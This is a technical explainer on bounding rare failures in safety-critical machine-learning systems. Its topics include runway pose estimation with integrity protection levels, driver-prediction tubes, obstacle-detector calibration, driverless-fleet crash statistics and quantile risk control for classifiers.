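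The allowance for sampling error was still too small. A rate of 4.5% in 67 frames is three misses, too few for the normal approximation that Salay and colleagues used. The exact binomial bound at the same confidence is about 15%, which raises the chance of 14 misses in a crowded scene from 0.21% to about 3.6%. Even the original figures, with a stopped car assumed at every intersection, give an upper bound of about one crash per 5,000 km. That bound is deliberately pessimistic and is not a prediction, but it is far too high to support a claim of safety.

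Salay and colleagues proposed handling dependence between frames with a different formula for each cause of error. They considered independence reasonable for rain, whose interference changes from frame to frame. If a car's surface reflects the laser badly, the problem lasts through the whole approach. Their worked example still assumes independence throughout, and they concede that this is wrong for unusual cars, where one miss probably means that the detector will miss the car in every later frame too.

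### A separate limit for unreadable signs

A compromise is to set aside part of the permitted risk for cases in which every image fails. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) does this for a robot guided by a vision-language model. It reserves a share of the risk for the worst contexts, in which the model cannot detect hazards reliably, and adds a safety margin in other contexts for correlation between successive observations.

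For the airport system, an engineer could reserve half of the 2 × 10⁻⁴ for signs that the network cannot read at all. This would hardly affect the requirement for the other signs. If their misses were independent, the tolerable miss rate per image would fall from 12.4% to 11.1%. It would be difficult to show that fewer than one sign in 10,000 is unreadable. Doing so with 95% confidence would require about 30,000 independently sampled signs, all readable, and repeat photographs of the same sign would not count. An airport could instead inspect its own signs and repaint the faded ones, but repainting would not solve the problem of signs obscured by fog.

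## Landing by camera: bounding position error during an approach

The airport sign detector gives a yes-or-no answer, but a camera that guides a landing has to supply a position, and the crew or autopilot must know at once whether to trust it. Satellite navigation receivers already deal with this problem by computing a bound on the error in each position. Researchers at Stanford University and Airbus have adapted the method to a neural network that locates runway corners. The aircraft can then check a percentile target on every image, in addition to the tests engineers run before it enters service.

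### From runway corners to a position

A typical system works in three stages. A detector finds the runway in the camera image and draws a box around it. A second network locates known points inside the box, usually the four corners of the runway. Conventional software then searches for the position and orientation, together called the pose, that minimise

Σ |yₖ − proj(ξₖ, β)|² / σₖ².

Here yₖ is the image position where the network detected corner k, ξₖ is that corner's surveyed location on the ground, and proj gives the image position where the corner would appear from pose β. The uncertainty σₖ gives less weight to corners that the network located less precisely.

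During an approach, a camera measures the aircraft's position much more precisely in some directions than in others. With a 25 mm lens and 3.4 µm pixels, the near edge of a 50 m wide runway spans about 184 pixels from 2 km away. Flying 10 m closer widens it by less than one pixel, so a tiny error in the image becomes a large error in distance. Moving 1 m sideways shifts the near corners by almost four pixels, but so does turning the nose by 0.03°. The software can separate the two only because a turn shifts the far corners as much as the near ones, while a sideways move shifts them less.

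Aviation uses three terms for the safety of such an estimate:

- The alert limit is the largest error that the operation can tolerate.
- The protection level is a bound computed in flight. The true error may exceed it without an alarm only with a small stated probability, even if some measurements are faulty.
- The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without an alarm.

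If the protection level is below the alert limit, the crew may use the estimate. Otherwise the system must signal that it is unavailable, and the crew relies on other instruments. Suppose the alert limit for sideways error is 10 m. The crew may use the estimate if the protection level is 6 m, but not if it is 14 m, even if the actual error is only 1 m. An overcautious bound is therefore safe but can make the system useless.

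### An uncertainty for each corner

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to estimate its own error. For each corner it produces a heat map over the image and takes the weighted average of the map's coordinates, which can locate the corner to within a fraction of a pixel. It also outputs a standard deviation σ for each coordinate. The standard training loss for such a network is, for one coordinate and up to a constant,

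(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ,

where y is the true coordinate and μ the predicted one. Claiming a small σ is costly when the error is large, and claiming a large σ is costly when the error is small, so the network does best by reporting its typical error for that kind of image.

The training set had 10,093 images and the validation set had 1,261, all from LARD, a public dataset of runway images made mostly with Google Earth. Each image was cropped to 224 × 224 pixels around the runway. Three versions of the network had mean errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels and processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop.

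They then checked calibration, or whether errors fell below each predicted percentile as often as they should. The smallest version was slightly overconfident, and the researchers suggested increasing every σ by about 20% for safety-critical use. They drew the validation images at random from the same data as the training images, so many of the runways may also have appeared in training.

### The consistency test from satellite navigation

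A network can report a small σ and still be badly wrong on an unfamiliar image, so σ alone is not enough. Valentin and colleagues added a test from receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which satellite receivers use to detect faulty signals. A receiver needs four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and its clock error. A fifth provides a check, because a faulty signal will usually be inconsistent with the other four.

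Four runway corners give eight measurements, one horizontal and one vertical for each, and the pose has six unknowns, so two measurements are spare. The software computes the best-fitting pose, projects the corners back into the image from that pose, and compares them with the network's predictions. If the differences are too large relative to the stated uncertainties, it rejects the image.

In one common failure, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No pose fits both the correct near corners and the misplaced far ones, so the differences were large. The researchers imposed the same 184 m error on all the validation images and found that the test statistic clearly separated these cases from normal ones. The test therefore catches one kind of large fault, but a protection level also has to account for faults small enough to pass the test.

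### Deriving the protection level

Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, extended the test to compute a bound. Near the estimated pose, a small change in pose moves the corners by a nearly proportional amount. After dividing each measurement by its standard deviation, they write

z = Hβ + v + f.

The vector z contains the eight scaled differences between the predicted corners and their expected places, and β is now the small correction to the pose. The matrix H describes how each corner shifts when each of the six unknowns changes. The ordinary noise v has independent Gaussian entries with a standard deviation of 1, and the fault f is zero when the network has made no gross error.

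The least-squares estimate is H†z, where H† = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ. Subtracting what this estimate explains leaves the residual

r = (I − HH†)(v + f).

Only the part of the fault that no change in pose could produce appears in the residual and can be detected. The rest becomes error in the pose estimate. For example, if the network shifts all four corners as a turn of the aircraft's nose would, the fit is perfect but the estimated orientation is wrong.

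Without a fault, the squared length of the residual follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard Gaussian variables, with one term for each spare measurement. With two spare measurements, as here, the squared length exceeds t with probability exp(−t/2), so a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁵ requires a threshold of about 23.0. A fault shifts the distribution upwards by an amount that depends on λ, the length of the fault's detectable part.

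If f could be anything, the protection level would be infinite, because a fault could move the estimate any distance and leave no residual. RAIM therefore works from a list of fault hypotheses. To detect a fault, the remaining good corners alone must determine the pose. The pose has six unknowns, so determining it takes three corners, and a four-corner system can monitor for only one faulty corner at a time. It also cannot tell which corner is wrong, since any three corners fit some pose.

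Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner is faulty with probability 10⁻⁴, independently of the others, and allow a total integrity risk of 10⁻⁵. They split this budget equally between ordinary noise and undetected faults.

| Hypothesis | Assumed probability | Share of the risk budget |
|---|---|---|
| No faulty corner | 0.9996 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Exactly one faulty corner | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two or more faulty corners | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | Negligible |

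The test may therefore miss a single-corner fault with probability 5 × 10⁻⁶ / (4 × 10⁻⁴), or 1.25%. With a threshold of 23.0, a fault that escapes this often has λ of about 6.95. For each corner, the software finds the fault direction that moves the estimate furthest for a given λ, and calls the ratio of the two the slope g. The protection level for one direction, such as sideways, is then

PL = 6.95 × (largest g) + 4.56 × σ,

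where σ is the standard deviation of the estimate in that direction. A Gaussian error exceeds 4.56 standard deviations with probability 5 × 10⁻⁶. Larger faults than the one in the formula are missed less than 1.25% of the time, and smaller ones move the estimate less than the first term allows.

### The simulated runway

Bruvik and colleagues applied the formula to a simulated runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, with a noise of one pixel in each coordinate. On a normal 3° approach, the bounds 2 km from the runway were:

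| Unknowns | Along the runway | Sideways and height |
|---|---|---|
| Position and orientation | Over 700 m | 24 to 52 m |
| Position only | Under 140 m | About 2.5 m and 6 m |

An aircraft on this path is only about 105 m above the ground, so a height bound of tens of metres is little use. With a sideways alert limit of 10 m, the system would be unavailable at 2 km if it estimated all six unknowns, but it could operate if another instrument supplied the orientation. The bounds shrink as the aircraft gets closer because the corners spread out in the image.

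The position-only figures assume that the supplied orientation is exact. By the geometry above, a heading error of 0.05° would move the estimate sideways by about 2 m, which is most of the 2.5 m bound. Such an error would often pass the test. A complete protection level would have to include the errors of the instrument that measures orientation.

The bound shrinks substantially as points are added. From 1 km away and 150 m up, the bound along the runway was over 400 m with four points, about 32 m with 20, and under 26 m with 30. In theory, with n points, the noise term is proportional to 1/√n and the fault term to n^(−3/4). Going from four points to 20 would cut the noise term by a factor of only about 2.2, but the bound fell by a factor of more than 12. Most of the improvement came from having more than two spare measurements. With five or more points, the system can also monitor two simultaneous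 faults. This makes the bound larger, but the difference shrinks as points are added.

The bound is proportional to the pixel noise, so the assumption of one pixel matters. Valentin and colleagues (2025) got errors of about one pixel in small crops, and they repeatedly halved the size of any image whose runway did not fit in the crop. In the 2026 simulation, the runway seen from 1 km is about 830 pixels tall, so the image would need halving twice. If the 2025 errors were measured in pixels of the shrunken image, as the description suggests, an error of one pixel would be four pixels in the original, and the 32 m bound would become about 130 m.

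### Errors in the far tail

The number 4.56 comes from the Gaussian distribution, and the data contain almost no errors that large. Valentin and colleagues defend the Gaussian model by arguing that corner errors are sums of many independent effects, such as camera noise and lighting, and that such sums tend towards a Gaussian distribution. That tendency weakens from the middle of the distribution to the far tail.

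Suppose the position error instead followed Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails, scaled to the same standard deviation. Both distributions put about 95% of errors within two standard deviations, so a calibration check at that level would hardly distinguish them. But the heavier-tailed error would exceed 4.56 standard deviations in about 0.2% of cases, 400 times the share the budget allows. Checking a probability of 10⁻⁵ directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 independent images with no exceedance (by the formula in the first section), while the validation set had 1,261 images.

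Overconfidence has a similar effect. If the true errors are 20% larger than the network predicts, the margin of 4.56 standard deviations is really 3.8, and ordinary noise exceeds it almost 30 times as often as intended. False alarms also become about 34 times as frequent. At 30 images a second, they would come about every 100 seconds instead of about once an hour, assuming the images are independent. Increasing every σ by 20% would fix both problems if the network were equally overconfident on every image, but an average correction does not help if it is overconfident only in haze or low sun.

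The calculation also covers only one image. A descent from 6 km to 280 m at 70 m/s takes about 82 seconds, during which a camera recording 30 images a second takes about 2,450 images. If each has a 10⁻⁵ chance of an undetected error beyond the protection level, the chance of at least one during the approach could be as high as 2.5%. The true figure depends on how long errors persist, as it did for the sign detector.

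### Faults missing from the list

Satellite operators have years of records from which to estimate how often a satellite fails, but no comparable records exist for networks that find runway corners. Bruvik and colleagues leave measuring the fault rate to future work. They state that operational use would require a limit on this rate and validation of the network's uncertainties.

The fault rate matters most for the hypotheses that the system does not monitor. If corners fail independently with probability p, the probability that two or more of the four are faulty is about 6p². At p = 0.13%, that uses up the entire budget of 10⁻⁵, so no finite protection level exists. Even if the 2025 network had made no gross errors on its 1,261 validation images, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.24% of images contain one.

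The assumption that corner faults are independent is even harder to defend. When the network put the far end of the runway 184 m too close, it misplaced two corners together. If such double faults occurred in one image in 10,000, the rate the researchers assume for a single corner, they would be about 1,700 times as common as in the table, and their probability alone would be ten times the whole risk budget. The test detects the 184 m error, but a four-corner protection level gives no guarantee for double faults in general, because some leave no residual.

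The aircraft also cannot use the residual to detect that the network has found the wrong runway. The four corners of a parallel runway of the same size would fit a pose perfectly, and the position could be wrong by the distance between the two runways. Adding more points on that runway would not help, because they would fit the same wrong pose. The aircraft would need an independent source to detect the error, such as satellite navigation or the runway number painted on the surface.

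### Bounds without a Gaussian assumption

Conformal prediction replaces the assumed distribution with a calibration set of labelled images kept out of training. An engineer computes the largest scaled corner error in each image, sorts these values and uses one near the top as the limit for new images. The set of possible poses contains every pose that keeps all the corners within this limit. Bruvik and colleagues describe an example by Yang and Pavone, who used conformal regions for points in an image to derive a set of poses.

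The guarantee does not require Gaussian errors or a fault list, as long as new images come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Gross errors, including those that affect several corners, are counted as they occur. But with n calibration images, the smallest failure probability the bound can guarantee on average is 1/(n + 1). Reaching 10⁻⁵ takes at least 99,999 independent images, while 1,261 images reach only about 0.08%. The Gaussian method appears to do better with little data because it assumes the shape of the tail where data are missing. Bruvik and colleagues also point out that existing conformal bounds do not divide up an integrity risk or lead to a decision against an alert limit.

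Formal verification aims for an error bound with no probability of failure. In *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) divided the possible poses into small regions and calculated which pixels the runway could occupy from anywhere in each region. Their filter removes all other pixels and checks whether the remaining lines have the shape of a runway. The region that matches must contain the true pose, so its size bounds the error. If a learned estimator gives an answer outside the region, the system uses the region's centre instead.

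The proof requires that nothing else in the image looks like a runway and that no noise touches the pixels close to the real one. A parallel runway would break the first condition, and fog or glare could break the second. The test used a model runway 30 cm long and a camera that records only black and white. It covered 27 regions, which took about nine hours to prepare, and kept the sideways position fixed. A real approach covers several kilometres and involves all six unknowns, so it would need far more regions or much larger ones with looser bounds.

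### What LARD 2.0 adds

The original LARD covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) released about 110,000 synthetic images of 260 busy airports, most of which have several runways. They rendered the same approaches with two flight simulators and three programs based on satellite imagery. They corrected the runway coordinates separately for each of the five, because an error of a few metres at a corner would make the label useless.

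The images come from a defined approach zone, between 6 km and 280 m from the runway and within 3° to either side. Half of the airports are used only for testing, so a network cannot do well by remembering a particular runway. The labels also cover runways just outside the zone. Of 8,178 such runways, a detector trained only on runways inside the zone found 4,632, while one trained on both kinds found 7,808.

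Networks trained on images from all five programs did best on average. A network trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on the rest. Errors can change greatly even from one simulation to another, so a bound computed from simulated images may not hold for real ones.

Bougacha and colleagues tested only the first stage, which draws a box around the runway. They scored it by mean average precision, which combines the share of runways found with the share of detections that are correct. The detector trained inside the zone scored 0.967 when a box had to overlap the true one by at least 50%, and 0.812 when the minimum was 75%. Both scores are averages, so they don't show any percentile of the corner or position error.

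The dataset is also less useful for tail estimates than its 110,000 images suggest, because they show only about 980 runways, each up to 30 times per program. If some runways have markings that confuse the network in every image, the sample size for detecting them is the number of runways reserved for testing, about 490. Even if those were a random sample, finding no confusing runway among them would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.6% of runways are confusing. The images show good weather, and the aircraft positions are spread evenly over the approach zone instead of following real traffic, though users can supply recorded flight paths and the flight simulators can add clouds and darkness.

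*PASS* (2026) describes a simulation system that combines camera and motion-sensor data for research on integrity during precision approaches. It supplies data for testing protection levels but does not compute them.

### Certification guidance

Guidance for certifying such systems is still incomplete. EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Its worked examples include a visual landing guidance system, according to the trade publication AIN (2024). A third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to automation with little or no human intervention.

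EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that the authorities ask how a developer verified "an appropriate level of performance" and whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge cases, but the paper sets no numerical level.

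An industry standard for developing aircraft systems with machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also late. In August 2025 the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US Department of Transportation's repository, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

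## Predicting drivers and obstacles: how much data a tail guarantee needs

A car has to predict where other drivers will go, and drivers occasionally do something very unusual. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) tested how well the usual prediction methods allow for such rare behaviour. They concluded that none of these methods could support the guarantees that road safety needs, and that collecting more data would not solve the problem in the near future.

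A planner that uses these methods draws a tube around the likely path of each nearby car and keeps its own vehicle out of the tube. The nearby car should stay inside its tube with probability 1 − δ, so the tube is a percentile bound on the car's position and δ is the exceedance probability. Almost all published methods used a δ of 0.001 or more. If δ is 0.001 for every ten seconds of driving, a car leaves its tube about once every 2.8 hours. Cheng and colleagues argued for a δ of 10⁻⁸, or about once every 278,000 hours.

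A rate of 10⁻⁸ per ten seconds lies between the crash and death rates for American drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts these at about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles and 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, which at 30 mph is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes and 10⁻⁹ deaths per ten seconds. However, a car that leaves its tube often hits nothing. If only one departure in 100 led to a crash, a δ of 10⁻⁶ would keep crashes to 10⁻⁸ per ten seconds.

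### Gaussian tubes and learned percentiles

The data came from highD, a collection of car paths recorded by drones above German motorways. The researchers cut the paths into ten-second pieces. Each method received the first two seconds and the surrounding traffic as input, and produced a tube for the remaining eight seconds. The researchers counted only departures from the tube within a two-second replanning period as violations, because a real planner keeps updating its predictions.

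Cheng and colleagues deliberately made the task easy. They trained each method only on paths that had similar traffic to a test path and stayed within 2 feet of it for the first two seconds. They also gave each method the lane the car would end up in.

Even so, a Gaussian model was accurate only for a δ of about 0.01 or more, and mixtures of two to four Gaussians did no better at low δ. The tube was also impractically wide. At five standard deviations, which the researchers equate with a δ of about 10⁻⁷, it reached into the neighbouring lanes and left other cars little room to drive alongside. A bell curve is a poor description of drivers, who nearly always keep to their lane but very occasionally swerve out of it. More data does not help when the assumed shape is wrong. In a test on artificial data with uneven noise, violations at low δ were about ten times as common as the fitted Gaussian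 predicted, however many training points the researchers added.

Quantile regression avoids assuming a shape by learning a percentile directly. To learn the percentile p of a quantity y, it looks for the prediction q with the smallest average penalty, where the penalty is

p × (y − q) if y > q, and (1 − p) × (q − y) otherwise.

At p = 0.99, a prediction that is 1 m too low costs 99 times as much as one that is 1 m too high. If F(q) is the probability that y ≤ q, raising q slightly changes the average penalty at the rate

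(1 − p) F(q) − p (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − p.

The penalty is therefore smallest when q is the percentile, where F(q) = p. For whole paths, Cheng and colleagues approximated the percentile with the smallest convex tube that contained a fraction 1 − δ of the training paths.

Quantile regression was much more accurate than the Gaussian model for δ above 0.1, but it deteriorated quickly below that. For a single number, this happens because the method can do no better than take the largest training value as its bound when δ is very small. With 10,000 training values and a requested δ of 10⁻⁸, the next value exceeds that bound with probability 1/10,001, as the first section showed, which is about 10,000 times the requested rate.

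The researchers defined the smallest trustworthy threshold, δ_min, as the lowest δ at which the expected and observed numbers of violations still roughly agreed. The logarithm of their ratio had to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which allows a factor of 1.6 if the logarithm is natural and 3.2 if it is base 10. δ_min was inversely proportional to the amount of data, so a threshold ten times smaller needed ten times as much data. If this trend continued, a threshold of 10⁻⁸ would require trillions of kilometres of driving data. For comparison, cars and trucks in the United States travelled about 5 trillion km in 2018.

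### Could another method need less data?

Cheng and colleagues argued that no alternative could scale better. They treated the tube as a classifier that separates ordinary paths from rare ones, and used a known lower bound on the number of examples N that a classifier needs to keep its error below δ:

N = Ω((1/δ) ln(1/δ) + d/δ).

The symbol Ω means "at least a constant times", and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the model can divide into two groups in every possible way. For a flexible model the second term dominates, which gives the same inverse relationship as in the experiment.

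The bound is weaker than this argument implies. The original version treats the error rate and the chance that training fails as separate quantities, but the formula above uses δ for both. More importantly, the bound describes the worst case. Every learning method needs this many examples for some distribution, but a method that correctly assumes something about drivers can need far fewer. The Gaussian model relied on such an assumption, but it was false. The argument therefore rules out better scaling only for methods that assume nothing about how drivers behave.

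The figure of trillions of kilometres also depends on what the tube has to guarantee. A δ of 10⁻⁸ at 95% confidence would require about 300 million independent ten-second paths with no violation, by the no-exceedance formula. At 100 km/h, that is about 83 million km. The study's requirement is probably larger because its tube has to be accurate for each kind of traffic situation, and any one situation is rare. Driverless cars have since covered several times 83 million km, so a single bound pooled over all situations may now be feasible. But a pooled bound would allow every violation to occur in the same situation, such as a merge onto a motorway.

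The researchers proposed adding the assumption that people follow rules of interaction. A planner could then rely on a "contract" that, for example, a driver who yields to a merging car will not then speed up and hit it. This would shrink the tube without trillions of kilometres of data. But some drivers break such rules because they are drunk, distracted or malicious, and measuring how often they do is another rare-event problem.

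### A robot's obstacle detector, calibrated room by room

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) aimed for a much looser guarantee, which a few hundred examples could support. Their four-legged robot crosses a room while a pre-trained network draws boxes around the chairs. The robot's route determines the angles from which it sees the chairs, so if engineers calibrate the detector on views from one route and the robot takes another, the guarantee no longer applies.

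They avoided this by treating a whole room as one case:

1. They simulated 400 rooms, each 8 m square with one to five chairs, and ran the detector from a fixed set of 2,000 positions.
2. For each room, they found the smallest margin that, added to every side of the predicted boxes, covered all the visible chairs from every position.
3. They sorted the 400 margins and chose one near the top to use in new rooms.

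The target was 99% confidence that the detector would miss part of a chair in at most 15% of new rooms. By the order-statistic formula in the first section, this requires the 357th smallest margin, which was about 0.75 m. Since the margin covers the worst of the sampled positions, the guarantee doesn't depend on the robot's route. Adding 0.75 m to each side of a chair blocks much of a small room, but the robot treats a spot as occupied only if every view so far has marked it occupied, so the blocked area shrinks quickly as the robot moves.

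The researchers also calibrated a second version on the miss rate averaged over rooms and positions, which gave a margin of only 0.05 m. In 100 new simulated rooms, this version missed part of a chair in 54% and hit one in 14%, while the version calibrated on whole rooms did neither. When the researchers changed the planner to favour more direct progress towards the goal, the version calibrated on the average missed part of a chair in more rooms (64%) but hit one in fewer (2%). The version calibrated on whole rooms missed part of a chair in 2% and still had no collisions.

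The size of the calibration set affected how often the robot reached its goal. In another experiment, the researchers split the rooms between retraining the detector and calibrating it. With 200 rooms for each, the margin was 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of trials. With 300 for retraining and 100 for calibration, the margin grew to 0.93 m and the success rate fell to 76%. A smaller calibration set requires a margin closer to the largest observed.

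The robot stayed safe in 27 of 30 real rooms, while the averaged version missed part of a chair in every room and collided in half of them. Three failures in 30 are consistent with a 15% limit but do not confirm it, because the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 24%. The real rooms also contained four to eight chairs, more than the calibration rooms, so the guarantee did not strictly apply to them.

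Lowering the limit from 15% to 0.1% of rooms would take at least 4,603 calibration rooms at the same confidence. The method also requires obstacles to stay still, so it excludes the drivers and pedestrians who make prediction hard.

### Thirty million hours without an event

Instead of guaranteeing prediction and detection separately, a developer could try to show by driving that the whole car rarely has a serious crash. For 95% confidence that the crash rate is below λ per hour, by the no-exceedance formula, the car must drive about 3/λ hours without a serious crash. For a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, that is 30 million hours, or 900 million miles at 30 mph. A single car driving day and night would take about 3,400 years.

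Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993 about software for aircraft and other life-critical systems, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait on average 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough, because the remaining faults tend to be rarer. For one program, they extrapolated from six repairs and estimated that 23 would be necessary, and that the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

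*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) addressed the same problem that year. In a later talk, Strigini (2025) recalled that Littlewood had begun asking in the 1980s how Airbus had turned a requirement of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight for its fly-by-wire controls into a claimed fact. Strigini acknowledged that scheduled air travel has nevertheless been remarkably safe. He argued that writing a claim in formal probabilities can show that it is outlandish, while a more modest version might be provable with additional evidence.

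In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. US traffic deaths were running at 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. A test fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

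### What driverless fleets have recorded

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below come from its published totals and percentages.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
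|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Any injury, at intersections between vehicles | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Any injury, front-to-rear between vehicles | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Any injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The evidence on injuries is strong. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison that found an 80% reduction in injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles, close to the current 82%. Even for serious crashes, the count of three implies a reduction of at least 86% with 95% confidence, if the human figure of 58 is exact. The true count could be higher than three because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot obtain the police report in time.

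Outside studies have had similar results. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's robotaxis over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but that is a different measure.

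Results for a single city can be based on very little data. Waymo's 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta means it had none in 8.6 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 1.9. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having no serious crashes over that distance.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, its mileage would correspond to about 3.6 deaths. A fleet with that rate would have no deaths over the same distance only 2.6% of the time, but at most one about 12% of the time. Showing a lower rate with 95% confidence takes 224 million miles with no deaths, 354 million with one and 470 million with two. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes motorways and country roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers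 only city streets. Its cars also drive only on roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

The fleet added more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it could reach 900 million within a few years. This weakens the 2016 argument that the necessary distance is impractical to drive. But most of these miles come from the taxi service itself, so they do not help a regulator who wants proof before passengers ride in the cars.

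### Four substitutes for mileage

Engineers have proposed several ways to support a claim about very rare failures without driving the full distance, all of which replace some of the miles with an assumption.

Redundancy relies on failures being independent. Butler and Finelli considered three versions of a program that vote once a second, each wrong with probability 10⁻⁶ per vote. They calculated that the majority is wrong about 10⁻⁸ times an hour if the versions fail independently, but that without independence the rate could be as high as about 10⁻², a million times greater. Testing cannot settle which is true, because if two versions failed together at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a century of continuous testing would have only about an 8% chance of revealing it. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and they failed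 together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Cheng and colleagues considered independence a fair assumption for sensors but not for predictions of human behaviour. If a driver does something extremely rare, all predictors trained on ordinary driving are likely to be wrong together.

Simulation lets a developer repeat rare events as often as needed. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This kind of testing requires simulated sensors and road users to behave like real ones. Because humans caused the reconstructed crashes, replaying them can't reveal new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

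Near misses are more common than crashes and so provide more data. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a near-miss warning measure, the safety margin, on programs that play Atari games. The margin is the number of random moves a program could make before its expected loss of points passed a limit. In the game Beamrider, 47% of the losses occurred in the 5% of moments with the smallest margins. Supervising only those moments would be efficient but would miss the other 53% of losses.

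To estimate a crash rate from milder events, an engineer also needs a stable ratio between the two. That ratio can vary between drivers. About 5.7% of human drivers' injury crashes involve a serious injury or death, compared with about 1.6% of Waymo's, though different reporting rules may explain part of the gap. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones instead of three. For another system, the same method could underestimate serious crashes.

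Prior evidence, such as design reviews or experience with earlier versions, can count as miles already driven. Suppose an engineer's initial belief about the death rate follows an exponential distribution with a mean of half the human rate, or 0.67 per 100 million miles. In a Bayesian calculation, this belief is equivalent to 149 million miles without a death. Reaching 95% confidence that the rate is below the human one takes 224 million such miles, so the engineer's judgement supplies two-thirds of the evidence and only 75 million more miles are needed.

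The same difficulty arises when a developer changes the software or moves into new conditions. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, and its current cities get little or no snow. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) treats this as an insurer's problem of deciding how much weight to give an existing record after conditions change. If a mile on dry city streets counts as only a tenth of a mile on snowy roads, Waymo's 271.3 million miles count as about 27 million snowy miles. More driving on dry streets can't show whether a tenth is the right weight.

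## Image and text classifiers: guaranteeing a percentile of the loss

Cheng and colleagues would have needed trillions of kilometres of data because they wanted a failure rate of 10⁻⁸. Designers of image and text classifiers often aim for something more modest, such as limiting the 90th percentile of the loss, for which a few hundred labelled cases can be enough. They can also adjust the classifier until it meets the target, instead of only testing it.

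A program can outline polyps, growths in the gut that can become cancerous, in endoscope images by giving every pixel a score between 0 and 1 and marking those above a threshold. With a lower threshold, it misses less of each polyp but marks more healthy tissue. Programs that label the objects in a photograph or the emotions in a comment work the same way, but score labels instead of pixels. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for choosing the threshold so that a percentile of the loss stays within a limit, with stated confidence and no assumption about the shape of the loss distribution.

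### A bound on the whole loss distribution

The method has four steps:

1. Run the program at one threshold on n held-out labelled cases and compute the loss on each.
2. From these losses, compute a lower bound on F(t), the probability that the loss on a new case is at most t. The bound must hold for every t at once, with confidence 1 − δ.
3. Convert this into an upper bound on the percentiles. If F(t) is at least 0.9, the 90th percentile is at most t.
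4. Repeat for the other thresholds and choose one whose bound meets the target.

The simplest bound for the second step comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. If Fₙ(t) is the share of the n losses that are at most t, then with confidence 1 − δ

F(t) ≥ Fₙ(t) − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) for every t.

With 500 cases and 95% confidence, the amount subtracted is 0.055. Suppose 478 of the 500 losses, or 95.6%, are at most 0.26. Then F(0.26) is at least 0.901, so the 90th percentile is at most 0.26.

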